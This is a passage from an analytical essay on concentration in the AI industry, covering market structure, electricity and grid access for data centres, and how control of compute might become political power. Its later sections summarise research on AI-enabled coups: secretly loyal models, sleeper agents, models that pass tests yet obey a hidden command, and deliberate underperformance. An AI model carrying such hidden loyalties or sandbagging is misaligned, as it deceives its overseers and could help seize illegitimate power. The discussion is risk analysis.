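| β | Gain in quality from doubling the spending | Firms the market supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 15% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 3.5% | 11.9 |

This equation connects Sutton's theory to Goldstein and Salib's power law. If extra spending brings only small improvements in quality, β is high and the market can support many firms. But β depends on quality as customers value it, which may differ greatly from a model's error rate. If an agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes wins most of a company's programming work, a small technical gain is a large gain in quality to the customer. In that case β is low and only a few firms survive, even though the power law is unchanged.

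Sutton's model fits the industry's general pattern of a few leaders, escalating budgets and rapid market growth that has not added firms at the top, but it doesn't fit current finances. In the model, each of N firms spends 1/N of its revenue on R&D, or about 23% with 4.3 firms. OpenAI's estimated R&D spending of $15 billion in 2025 was about 115% of its $13.1 billion revenue. Investors are paying for a future market several times larger, and they may be financing more developers than that market will support.

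### Stable oligopoly or one survivor

Sutton's model predicts a small number of firms, but more than one, and it assumes that rivals can buy quality on equal terms. The intelligence feedback loop would break that assumption. If the leader's own models make its research more productive, it gets more progress per dollar than its rivals, and they can't catch up just by matching its budget. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as putting automated AI research at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the effort fails.

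Under a stable oligopoly, the market would stay much as it was in 2026. The lead would change hands, followers would stay less than a year behind, and a developer that raised its prices would lose customers. R&D spending would settle at a level that several companies could fund from revenue. Sevilla and colleagues note that oligopolies are often very profitable because customers have few alternatives, so higher margins at several developers at once would not be evidence that the market was moving towards monopoly.

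If the market were moving towards one firm, the leader's advantage should widen with each generation of models, even over rivals with similar amounts of compute. Some rivals would stop training frontier models and rent out their chips or resell the leader's model instead. A bankruptcy caused by poor management or excessive debt would be weaker evidence, especially if another company bought the research team and continued its work. The clearest sign would be if, after rivals had left, the remaining leader could raise its prices and no investor would finance a challenger.

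A few companies could control compute even if model developers compete with one another. Goldstein and Salib exclude chips, cloud computing and electricity from their analysis, but accept that the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that vertical integration and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, may further concentrate both infrastructure and models. Several developers could compete on price and still pay most of their revenue to the same few owners of chips and data centres.

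## Does access to electricity decide who can build?

Data centres need electricity, but the total is small compared with what a large country generates, and no AI company is close to controlling the national supply by buying it up. If the 1.9 gigawatts (GW) that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 ran all year, it would consume 16.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 0.4% of the roughly 4,430 TWh the United States generates annually. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of compute by October 2026. Even if all of it ran continuously, it would use 131 TWh, or 3% of US generation.

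The scarce resource is firm supply at a particular site by a particular date. Firm supply is electricity that a utility commits to deliver at any hour, except in emergencies. Builders can finish a data centre in a year or two, according to the consultancy Deloitte, but *Bypassing the Grid*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, found that connecting one to the grid can take as long as seven years. Anyone who already has a connection or a generator can therefore open years before a rival with as much money and as many chips.

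### From site to supply

Suppose a company wants 300 megawatts (MW) for a new data centre by a certain date. It secures land, usually near a high-voltage line, and asks the local utility for service. Engineers simulate the grid with the new demand added, including what would happen if a line or power station failed at the busiest hour. If a transformer or line would overload, their study lists the upgrades needed, with a price and a construction schedule. The company signs a contract, posts money as security and waits for the upgrades to be built. Once connected, it pays under a tariff, a schedule of prices and conditions that a regulator has approved.

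New power stations go through a different process, in which the grid operator checks whether the lines can carry their output. Permission to draw 300 MW adds no generation, so a region can approve more demand than it can serve. This is a current concern for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, and serves the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions that pay generators to be available in future years. The auction for 2027/2028 fell 6,600 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to the compliance firm Certrec.

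PJM has a queue for generators but none for large users. Instead, utilities collect customers' requests and submit them as adjustments to PJM's demand forecast (PJM, 2026). Twelve utilities did so in September 2026. PJM expects firm commitments, such as a signed obligation to take service, for projects in the next few years, and treats later projects as less certain. Utilities must also ask customers whether they have filed the same request elsewhere. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a temporary PJM track that lets up to ten generation projects a year skip most of the wait. Each project must supply at least 250 MW and be able to start within three years, and its developer must deposit $15,000 per MW. PJM expects the process to take about ten months from application to agreement.

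In November 2026 PJM proposed studying large users and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Planners could then match new demand with new supply. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for an association of corporate electricity buyers, that the change would slow down both users and generators. That could well happen if one large project withdrew midway and planners had to redo the study for everyone else.

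Queue totals are a poor guide to future demand. Requests in Texas stood at 438 GW in June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). By August they had reached an estimated 474 GW. If the projects drew that much power all year, they would use about 94% as much electricity as the United States generates. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reported that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, doesn't believe its own forecasts, which imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years. Developers file speculative requests, sometimes for one project in several locations, because a place in the queue is valuable and has been cheap to get. The Uptime Institute expects data centres to use only about a quarter of the capacity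 planned for giant sites (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026).

Grid operators can't ignore the requests either, because a shortage would put everyone's supply at risk. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of new capacity, but utilities then lowered their forecasts. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who say the purchase might now be as small as 630 MW. Because the target could fall by nine-tenths within a year, it is weak evidence of how short of electricity the region will be.

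### Why availability matters more than price

A supplier can exert pressure by raising its price or by refusing to deliver. The effect of a higher price depends on how much of the buyer's cost the input accounts for. Let c be the lowest cost of producing one unit of compute, p the price of electricity and x the amount of electricity each unit needs. The elasticity of unit cost, meaning the percentage by which cost rises when p rises by 1%, is

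(∂c/∂p) × (p/c) = px/c = s

where s is electricity's share of total cost. The first step uses Shephard's lemma, a standard result in economics: a firm that already uses the cheapest mix of inputs gains almost nothing by adjusting that mix after a small price change, so ∂c/∂p is simply x. If the firm cannot substitute at all, the formula also holds for large changes. If it can, the share overstates the damage.

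Amazon's $35 billion campus in Indiana gives a rough value for s. Running continuously at 1.1 GW, it would use about 9.6 TWh a year, which costs $580 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Spreading the construction cost over five years adds $7 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 8% of the total. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the share is 12%. The true share is pushed up by buildings outlasting chips and down by staff and financing costs. Doubling the $60 price would therefore raise the cost of compute by about 8%, a significant increase but one that a developer with a better model could absorb.

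Refusing to deliver electricity does far more damage, because chips produce nothing without it. If a data centre receives 30% less electricity than it needs, and cannot run its chips more efficiently, its output falls by about 30%, even though electricity accounts for only 8% of its costs. *Behind-the-Meter AI Projects Surge in U.S*, from NAM, an American manufacturers' association, cites a Cleanview estimate that data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt costs about $530,000 a year to supply, roughly a twentieth of that revenue. If paying double for five years let an owner open one year earlier, the extra $2.6 million per megawatt would still be much less than the revenue gained. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of opening early, since revenue isn't profit and a company that expects a delay can order its chips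 later. But it explains why developers accept expensive electricity and fight over how soon they can get it.

It also explains why existing grid connections have become valuable. Bitcoin-mining companies had secured large electricity supplies before the AI boom, and some now lease their sites to AI companies, as Core Scientific does to CoreWeave.

### The utility's monopoly and the bill for upgrades

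A data centre usually can't switch to another electric utility. In much of the United States, state law gives one company a franchise, the exclusive right to deliver electricity in its territory. In return, the utility must serve everyone there at prices that a state commission approves. The usual justification is that electricity delivery is a natural monopoly, meaning that one network can serve an area at lower cost than competing networks could. Some states let customers choose who generates their electricity, but even there a single company owns the local wires.

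Franchise law also restricts how companies can bypass the utility. A company can often generate electricity for its own use, but a neighbouring power station that sells to it directly may count as an unlicensed utility. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that states keep authority over retail sales and the siting of generators, so developers who build beside a power station still have to deal with these laws.

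Utilities traditionally spread the cost of new lines and power stations across all their customers, which worked when demand grew gradually. But a single AI data centre can need as much investment as an entire class of customers. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for one site and plans to recover it evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten, $400 million remains unpaid, and a million other customers could owe $400 each. The utility may be less concerned about this risk than its customers are. Latitude Media's *Is gas really winning the AI race* notes that utilities that own their power stations have a business model that rewards large capital projects.

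Most commissions start from cost causation, the principle that customers should pay for the investments they make necessary. PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that 27 states had bills on large electricity users pending in early 2026. Idaho's law, in effect since July, requires any new customer above 50 MW to sign a contract that the state commission approves. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, show that the customer pays its share of new generation and power lines, and protect other customers if the project fails.

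Such protections can favour the largest companies. Orrick describes agreements between utilities and companies such as Amazon that include termination fees and heavy financial security, often equal to the expected cost of ten years' energy. For a 500 MW site at $60 per megawatt-hour, that would be about $2.6 billion. Amazon can guarantee such a sum, but a start-up probably has to rent from a company that can. But because the rules apply only above a certain size, a company might avoid some of the burden by spreading its hardware across many smaller sites. A 40 MW data centre falls below Idaho's limit and could hold about 37,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to watts in OpenAI's fleet.

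### Federal and Texan rules in 2026

State commissions control retail prices, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. It proposed to define a large user as one that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connects at 69 kilovolts or more and does not share a site with its own generator. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, the orders did not change any tariff. The law firm White & Case says they apply only to the regional operators and leave a wider rulemaking open for the rest of the country.

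The hardest dispute is over who loses power when supply runs short. PJM wanted the right to cut supply to large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It also rejected "bring your own new capacity" rules, which would have suited companies rich enough to finance a power station. Similar rules may return, since other grid operators included them in their November proposals. The Department of Energy wants PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is dropped, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

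Regulators have had more success with non-firm service, which connects customers sooner if they accept interruptions. FERC has allowed large users in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, to take this service for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, interim service in PJM should let data centres start before all the upgrades are complete. Interruptible power suits training runs, which can pause and resume, better than services that customers expect at any hour. A company with only one site can't move urgent work elsewhere during an interruption, as a hyperscaler can.

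Texas makes most of its own rules because its main grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. In June it approved a process for studying large requests in batches, beginning with Batch Zero. In August Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the first batch (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Projects that do not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A thorough audit would expose any company holding places in the queue for capacity it doesn't intend to use. Holding places this way is the most plausible way for an AI company to shut rivals out of a region. So far there is strong evidence of speculation, but little evidence that anyone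 has deliberately used the queue against a competitor.

### Power stations for a single customer

Many developers have stopped waiting for a grid connection and plan to generate electricity on site, or "behind the meter", usually from natural gas. In Virginia, a utility told Vantage Data Centers that it couldn't connect its site for many years. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines instead, and the site has run entirely on them since September 2025. Vantage still plans to join the grid eventually.

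In November 2026, the Better Data Center Project put planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres at 177 GW, repeating a figure from its October report. Martos counted 189 GW in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an August report for the research group Global Energy Monitor. Two news reports give worldwide counts by the energy consultancy BloombergNEF: Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's figures for how much is running.

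| Reported by | Date | What it counts | Planned or in development | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | March 2026 | On-site gas, worldwide | about 114 GW | about 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Martos | August 2026 | Gas plants to power data centres directly, US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not given |
| EconoTimes | November 2026 | Gas plants proposed alongside data centres, worldwide | 181 GW (165 GW in the US) | not given | not given |
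| Better Data Center Project | November 2026 | Gas plants dedicated to data centres | 177 GW | not given | not given |
| Newsroom America | November 2026 | On-site gas, US | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

Cleanview counts only about 4% of the planned capacity as running and 14% as under construction. The planned totals are also implausibly large. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, forecast that all AI in the United States would need just over 28 GW by 2026. 177 GW of generators also could not run 177 GW of data centres, because a site without a grid connection needs spare units to cover repairs and breakdowns.

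Still, plants are starting up faster than Cleanview expected. Earlier in 2026 it predicted that 2.8 to 3.2 GW would be operating by the end of the year, but it later counted 4.9 GW. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, says that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October and that construction roughly quadrupled. Cleanview changed its tracking method in the same period, so some of the increase may come from better counting.

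Developers who leave the grid depend on a different set of suppliers. Three manufacturers dominate the market for large gas turbines, and Martos reports growing backlogs and waits of several years. Deloitte does not expect gas plants that have no equipment under contract to be available until the 2030s. Some developers have turned to piston engines and to turbines derived from aircraft engines. Anthropic, which owns almost none of the data centres it uses, has committed $3.4 billion to 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators. That is $2 million per megawatt, or about 6% of what the Indiana campus cost per megawatt, which is a modest premium for earlier access. Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply only about a quarter of the contracted capacity it could trace to specific Anthropic sites. The company will depend on the grid for most of the rest.

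On-site plants still need fuel and permits. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW plant at a data centre in Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI and its partners. xAI ran some of its turbines in Memphis without permits and is still in court over them.

Buyers of nuclear power wait much longer unless the reactor already exists. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gave its owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it. Amazon's 2025 contract with Talen Energy covers up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant, which was already running. A restart adds to the region's supply, whereas Amazon's purchase mostly redirects electricity that someone else would have used. Neither buyer owns or operates the plant that supplies it.

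A technology company does gain ownership when it buys an energy company. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion, plus debt, for Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres. If technology companies did this on a large scale, the claim that they could control energy would be stronger. Martos's figures imply that the 189 GW in development equals about a third of the existing American gas fleet. Generators built for data centres could later connect to the grid and sell to the public, and everyone's supply would then depend partly on their owners, particularly on the hottest and coldest days. But most of those generators don't exist yet, outside developers rather than AI companies will own many of them, and selling to the public would bring the owners under the same regulators as other generators. Other users are more likely to be harmed indirectly,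 because more demand for gas could raise gas bills for the roughly 60% of American households that use it for heating or cooking.

### Local opposition

Towns and counties can block a data centre even when its owner has the chips, the money and a promise of electricity. Residents object to noise, water use, pollution and possible higher bills. Some of Vantage's neighbours in Virginia live a few hundred feet from turbines that they compare to jet engines. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the backlash as a test of whether the public has a democratic say in who controls AI. On that view, local officials have a veto that neither antitrust law nor federal AI policy provides.

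A local veto covers only a small area, though. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer pursued the site outside the city limits, and in December the state's utility commission approved the project's electricity contract. Refusals may limit the size of single sites and slow the industry, but they can also strengthen the companies that built early by making existing electricity connections more valuable. Large developers can also absorb refusals more easily because they can pursue many sites at once, while a small developer may depend on a single application.

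### Energy-rich states as hosts

Governments that control both land and electricity can give a developer a date for receiving power, which American utilities often cannot. In the Gulf monarchies, the state or its ruling family typically controls the utility, the land and much of the investment, so one decision can replace years of separate approvals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size it would use about 44 TWh a year, slightly more than the output of the country's Barakah nuclear plant, which supplies roughly a quarter of its electricity. The campus would therefore take a far larger share of the UAE's supply than any American project would take of US supply, and it would still need American permission to import advanced chips. The host government could also cut off or take over the site in a dispute, which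 gives both sides a reason to settle the terms in advance.

China has added the most electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and the state owns its grid companies and largest generators. Yet it hosts only a fraction as much AI compute as the United States, and Huawei's Horinger campus gets less computing from each megawatt than a site full of Nvidia chips would. China could connect many more such campuses within a few years if it had the chips for them.

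## How could control of compute turn into political power?

Political power is the ability to make or block decisions that bind other people. The owner of a data centre can decide who rents it, but that doesn't let them pass laws or command soldiers. Anyone who thinks concentrated compute threatens democracy therefore has to explain how control of compute could lead to political power.

Control of compute could turn into political power in five main ways. An owner could spend monopoly profits on influence. It could also threaten to cut off customers that depend on its service. A ruler could use AI in place of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need. A developer could turn a small lead in automated AI research into a large one. A government could take over private compute or dictate its use. Hardware matters in all five cases but is not enough on its own in any of them.

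| Route | What control of compute contributes | What else the route needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying influence | Profits, if few rivals can offer the same capacity | Profits that last, and decisions that money can sway |
| Refusing service | The ability to switch a customer off | A customer with no quick substitute, and a contract that permits it |
| Replacing people | Enough chips to run millions of AI workers | AI as capable as the people it replaces, loyal to one person or group, and already at work in the government or army |
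| Compounding a research lead | Chips for experiments and for running AI researchers | The best model, and a way to keep its results from rivals |
| State control | Buildings that officials can find and enter | Legal authority or force, plus the model and people able to run it |

### Spending profits on influence

Lobbying pays off financially for a company, on average, when the value of a favourable government decision, multiplied by the increase in the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of the campaign. If the decision is worth $10 billion, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth $100 million. The decision's value usually grows with the company's size, but the cost of lobbying for it may not, so large companies can get more from each dollar they spend on influence.

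AI developers don't yet have monopoly profits to spend on politics. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Developers can still spend their investors' money, and the hyperscalers have profitable businesses outside AI, so the lack of monopoly profits makes political spending harder but doesn't prevent it. Rival companies are a bigger obstacle, because they have a reason to lobby against any rule that would favour one developer over them. Political spending is more likely to succeed when the whole industry wants the same thing, which can happen without a monopoly.

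*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a more extreme version. A company or country with a temporary monopoly on very advanced AI might earn trillions of dollars a year and grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined. By comparison, no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Governments would still exist, but they might be unable to enforce decisions that the monopolist opposed.

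The time this would take depends on the difference in growth rates. If a company's output grows at rate g and everyone else's at rate r, its share of world output, s, follows

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))ᵗ

where s₀ is the starting share and t is the number of years. A company that started at 1% and doubled every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would produce half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about 14. With growth of 20% a year, reaching half would take 30 years.

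AI companies have more than doubled in size in a year, but from a small base, and none has sustained that growth long enough to test the forecast. A company that sells services is paid out of its customers' income, so to pass half of world output it would have to produce mainly for its own owners, using land, factories and raw materials that governments can tax or withhold. 80,000 Hours acknowledges many such complications and calls its economic routes quite speculative.

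### Refusing service

A threat to cut off a customer works if the customer would lose much more than the provider. The provider would lose the contract, while the customer would have to stop everything that relies on the service until it found another supplier. The customer's dependence therefore matters more than the provider's size.

Suppliers of ordinary software already cut customers off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. That September Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly planned to move the data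 to Amazon. A customer can lose a service almost overnight, but courts and rival suppliers can limit the damage.

Governments also deny access to compute, on a larger scale. The main example is the American ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China, though smuggling and renting chips abroad have weakened it.

In the best-documented dispute between a state and an AI supplier, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the rest of the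 timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

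The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

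Refusing did not let Anthropic dictate military policy. By its own account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, while the Pentagon could turn to other developers. The 180-day limit roughly indicates how long the Pentagon thought it might need to stop relying on Claude. The Pentagon would have been in a weaker position if there had been only one capable supplier or if Claude had been harder to remove.

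This dispute was over the terms for using a model, but it nearly extended to compute. Judge Lin also blocked an order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Read literally, that order would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supplied most of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through its cloud providers without owning any chips.

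Long rental contracts discourage a landlord from choosing to cut off a developer, because the landlord would lose the rent and might owe damages. They offer less protection when a government orders the cut-off, because contracts often excuse a landlord from obligations that have become illegal to fulfil.

### Ruling without people's cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, explains in an interview with Filan (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) how this ability to refuse limits two kinds of coup.

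In a military coup, part of the army seizes the government. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups in terms of what soldiers expect one another to do. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. The plotters might capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and wait. If nobody contradicts them, each unit concludes that the others have accepted the coup, and accepts it too. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know they are the majority. But the new rulers still need everyone else's cooperation. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed over power to a more democratic government after widespread discontent.

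In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nothing constrains him, as happened in Venezuela. He needs supporters throughout, and must give them a justification they can accept. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less secure against executive coups.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for cooperation. They consider AI that can control robots and surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They stress that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those that existed at the time.

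Their first concern is singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce that openly obeys one person or a small group. This could arise without anyone planning a coup. An army in a hurry might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. A president might demand AI officials that follow his directives with only minimal legal checks. A company might drop ethical limits on its AI engineers because they slow the work down. Writing better rules is difficult because leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI system may be unable to determine whether an order is legal, particularly when courts and officials disagree.

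Compute determines how large an AI workforce could be. Forethought estimates that a developer could run between one billion and ten billion copies by 2030 if AI were as efficient as the human brain. Existing hardware would support far fewer. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at peak, and a common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, although that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. On these assumptions, the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 could run about 3.5 million brain-equivalents at once, while Amazon employs about 1.5 million people. But nobody has shown that software can match people's work at that efficiency, and the number of chips does not affect whose instructions the AI follows.

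Only the most extreme version of this scenario requires a fully automated army. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of an automated force secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Programming military AI to stay out of politics would therefore protect a government only if someone else could stop the 10%.

Armies buy weapons slowly and can use several suppliers, so a single developer would find it hard to place loyal systems throughout an army. Forethought replies that war, or the fear of it, could lead an army to deploy AI before testing it properly. Militaries already use AI, but no country has replaced its soldiers with it, and this route to power remains a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegating decisions to AI doesn't establish that people have permanently lost control. They may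 keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A claim that they have lost any of these needs its own evidence.

### Secret loyalties

Even if everyone refused to use AI that openly served one person, a developer could build AI that did so secretly. In Forethought's scenario of how this might spread, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model then trains its successors to be secretly loyal to him too. Eventually the company's AI designs military systems that behave normally in tests but will act for him when he gives the order.

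This plan depends on control of the training process rather than ownership of hardware. An executive could carry it out on rented chips, but the chips' owner would have no direct way to do so. Spreading ownership of data centres would therefore do little to prevent it.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult because so many employees would have to help or ignore it. The danger would increase if AI did that work instead. Detection may also improve, but the developer's AI might be better at hiding a loyalty than an outside auditor's AI is at finding it. Auditors also may not get access to the training data or the model's internal workings.

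### Exclusive access to the strongest models

The third part of Forethought's argument is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Access could become concentrated in a few AI projects, and among a few people within a project.

Rising costs could leave fewer developers at the frontier of AI. Automated research could widen the leader's advantage, and a government might merge competing laboratories into one national project. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them. Compute matters because a developer without enough chips can't compete.

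The organisation running an AI project decides who can use its models. As models become more dangerous, a company may have good reasons to limit which employees have access. A chief executive or senior official could still demand unrestricted use. If AI also replaced the researchers, few people would still need access or be able to report misuse. The leaders could then direct more of the company's compute to their own projects and conceal how capable their models had become.

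Forethought sets out four ways in which plotters could gain military force, and they depend on compute to very different degrees.

| Path | What happens | What the plotters must control |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI follows a leader's illegal orders | The chain of command |
| Secret loyalties | Military AI obeys someone outside the chain of command | The training process at a developer |
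| Hacking | Plotters disable some military AI systems and take over others | A far better hacking model, and the compute to run it at scale |
| Secret build-up | AI designs new weapons and robots manufacture them | A large amount of compute, plus factories and materials |

These dangers can reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access could use it to hide a loyalty to himself in a model, and a secretly loyal model could underperform for everyone except him. Exclusive access could also help a president carry out an ordinary executive coup by giving him better legal and political strategy than his opponents.

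Data centres are visible and immobile, which is a stronger objection to a secret build-up than to the other paths. Satellite images were enough to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, and a private army would also need factories. A government could notice these sites long before they produced a useful weapon. But satellite images show only a data centre's size, and a company could secretly use one it had built for ordinary customers.

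Developers have already begun withholding frontier models from general release. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help, only to its own staff, a few customers, and partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners could use it to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

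These restrictions reduce the danger from criminals and hostile states, but they also let one company decide who can use an important capability and who can prepare defences against it. They don't amount to the personal control that Forethought fears, since many employees and partner organisations still have access. Frontier capabilities have also usually become widely available in less than a year, so anyone with early access would have to use the advantage quickly.

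### A research lead that compounds

A short lead matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and the efficiency of AI software doubles every T months. The leader's software is then

2^(L/T)

times as efficient as the follower's. At the recent rate of one doubling every eight months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 30% more efficient. If AI took over the research and doublings came every month, the same three months would make the leader eight times as efficient. With a doubling every two weeks, the ratio would be about 90.

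The follower is no further behind in time, and it catches up if progress slows. The leader would therefore have to use its temporary advantage to gain something lasting, such as control of rivals' chip supply or of a government. Or the lead could grow through the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which the better model speeds up its developer's research.

Compute limits both the leading developer and the follower, because AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Suppose that, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundredfold increase in AI researchers would then raise output only tenfold. The gain would be smaller still if thinking were a poorer substitute for experiments. A follower with more chips might then overtake a leader with better software. Limited chip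 factory capacity and the time needed to build robots or test medicines would also slow the conversion of better software into wealth or military force.

Gaps between the leading developers have so far been short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei had an interest in making the race sound close, because he was explaining why delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks was a substantial sacrifice. But the lead has moved between companies since 2023, which supports his view.

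Amodei also takes compounding seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without human guidance. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on further capabilities. Two weeks make little difference at the current rate of progress, but if software efficiency doubled every two weeks, a company that waited would forgo a whole doubling and be under far more pressure to abandon the delay. Lasting leads from automated research are still a forecast, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback may be too weak to produce them.

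### When the state takes control

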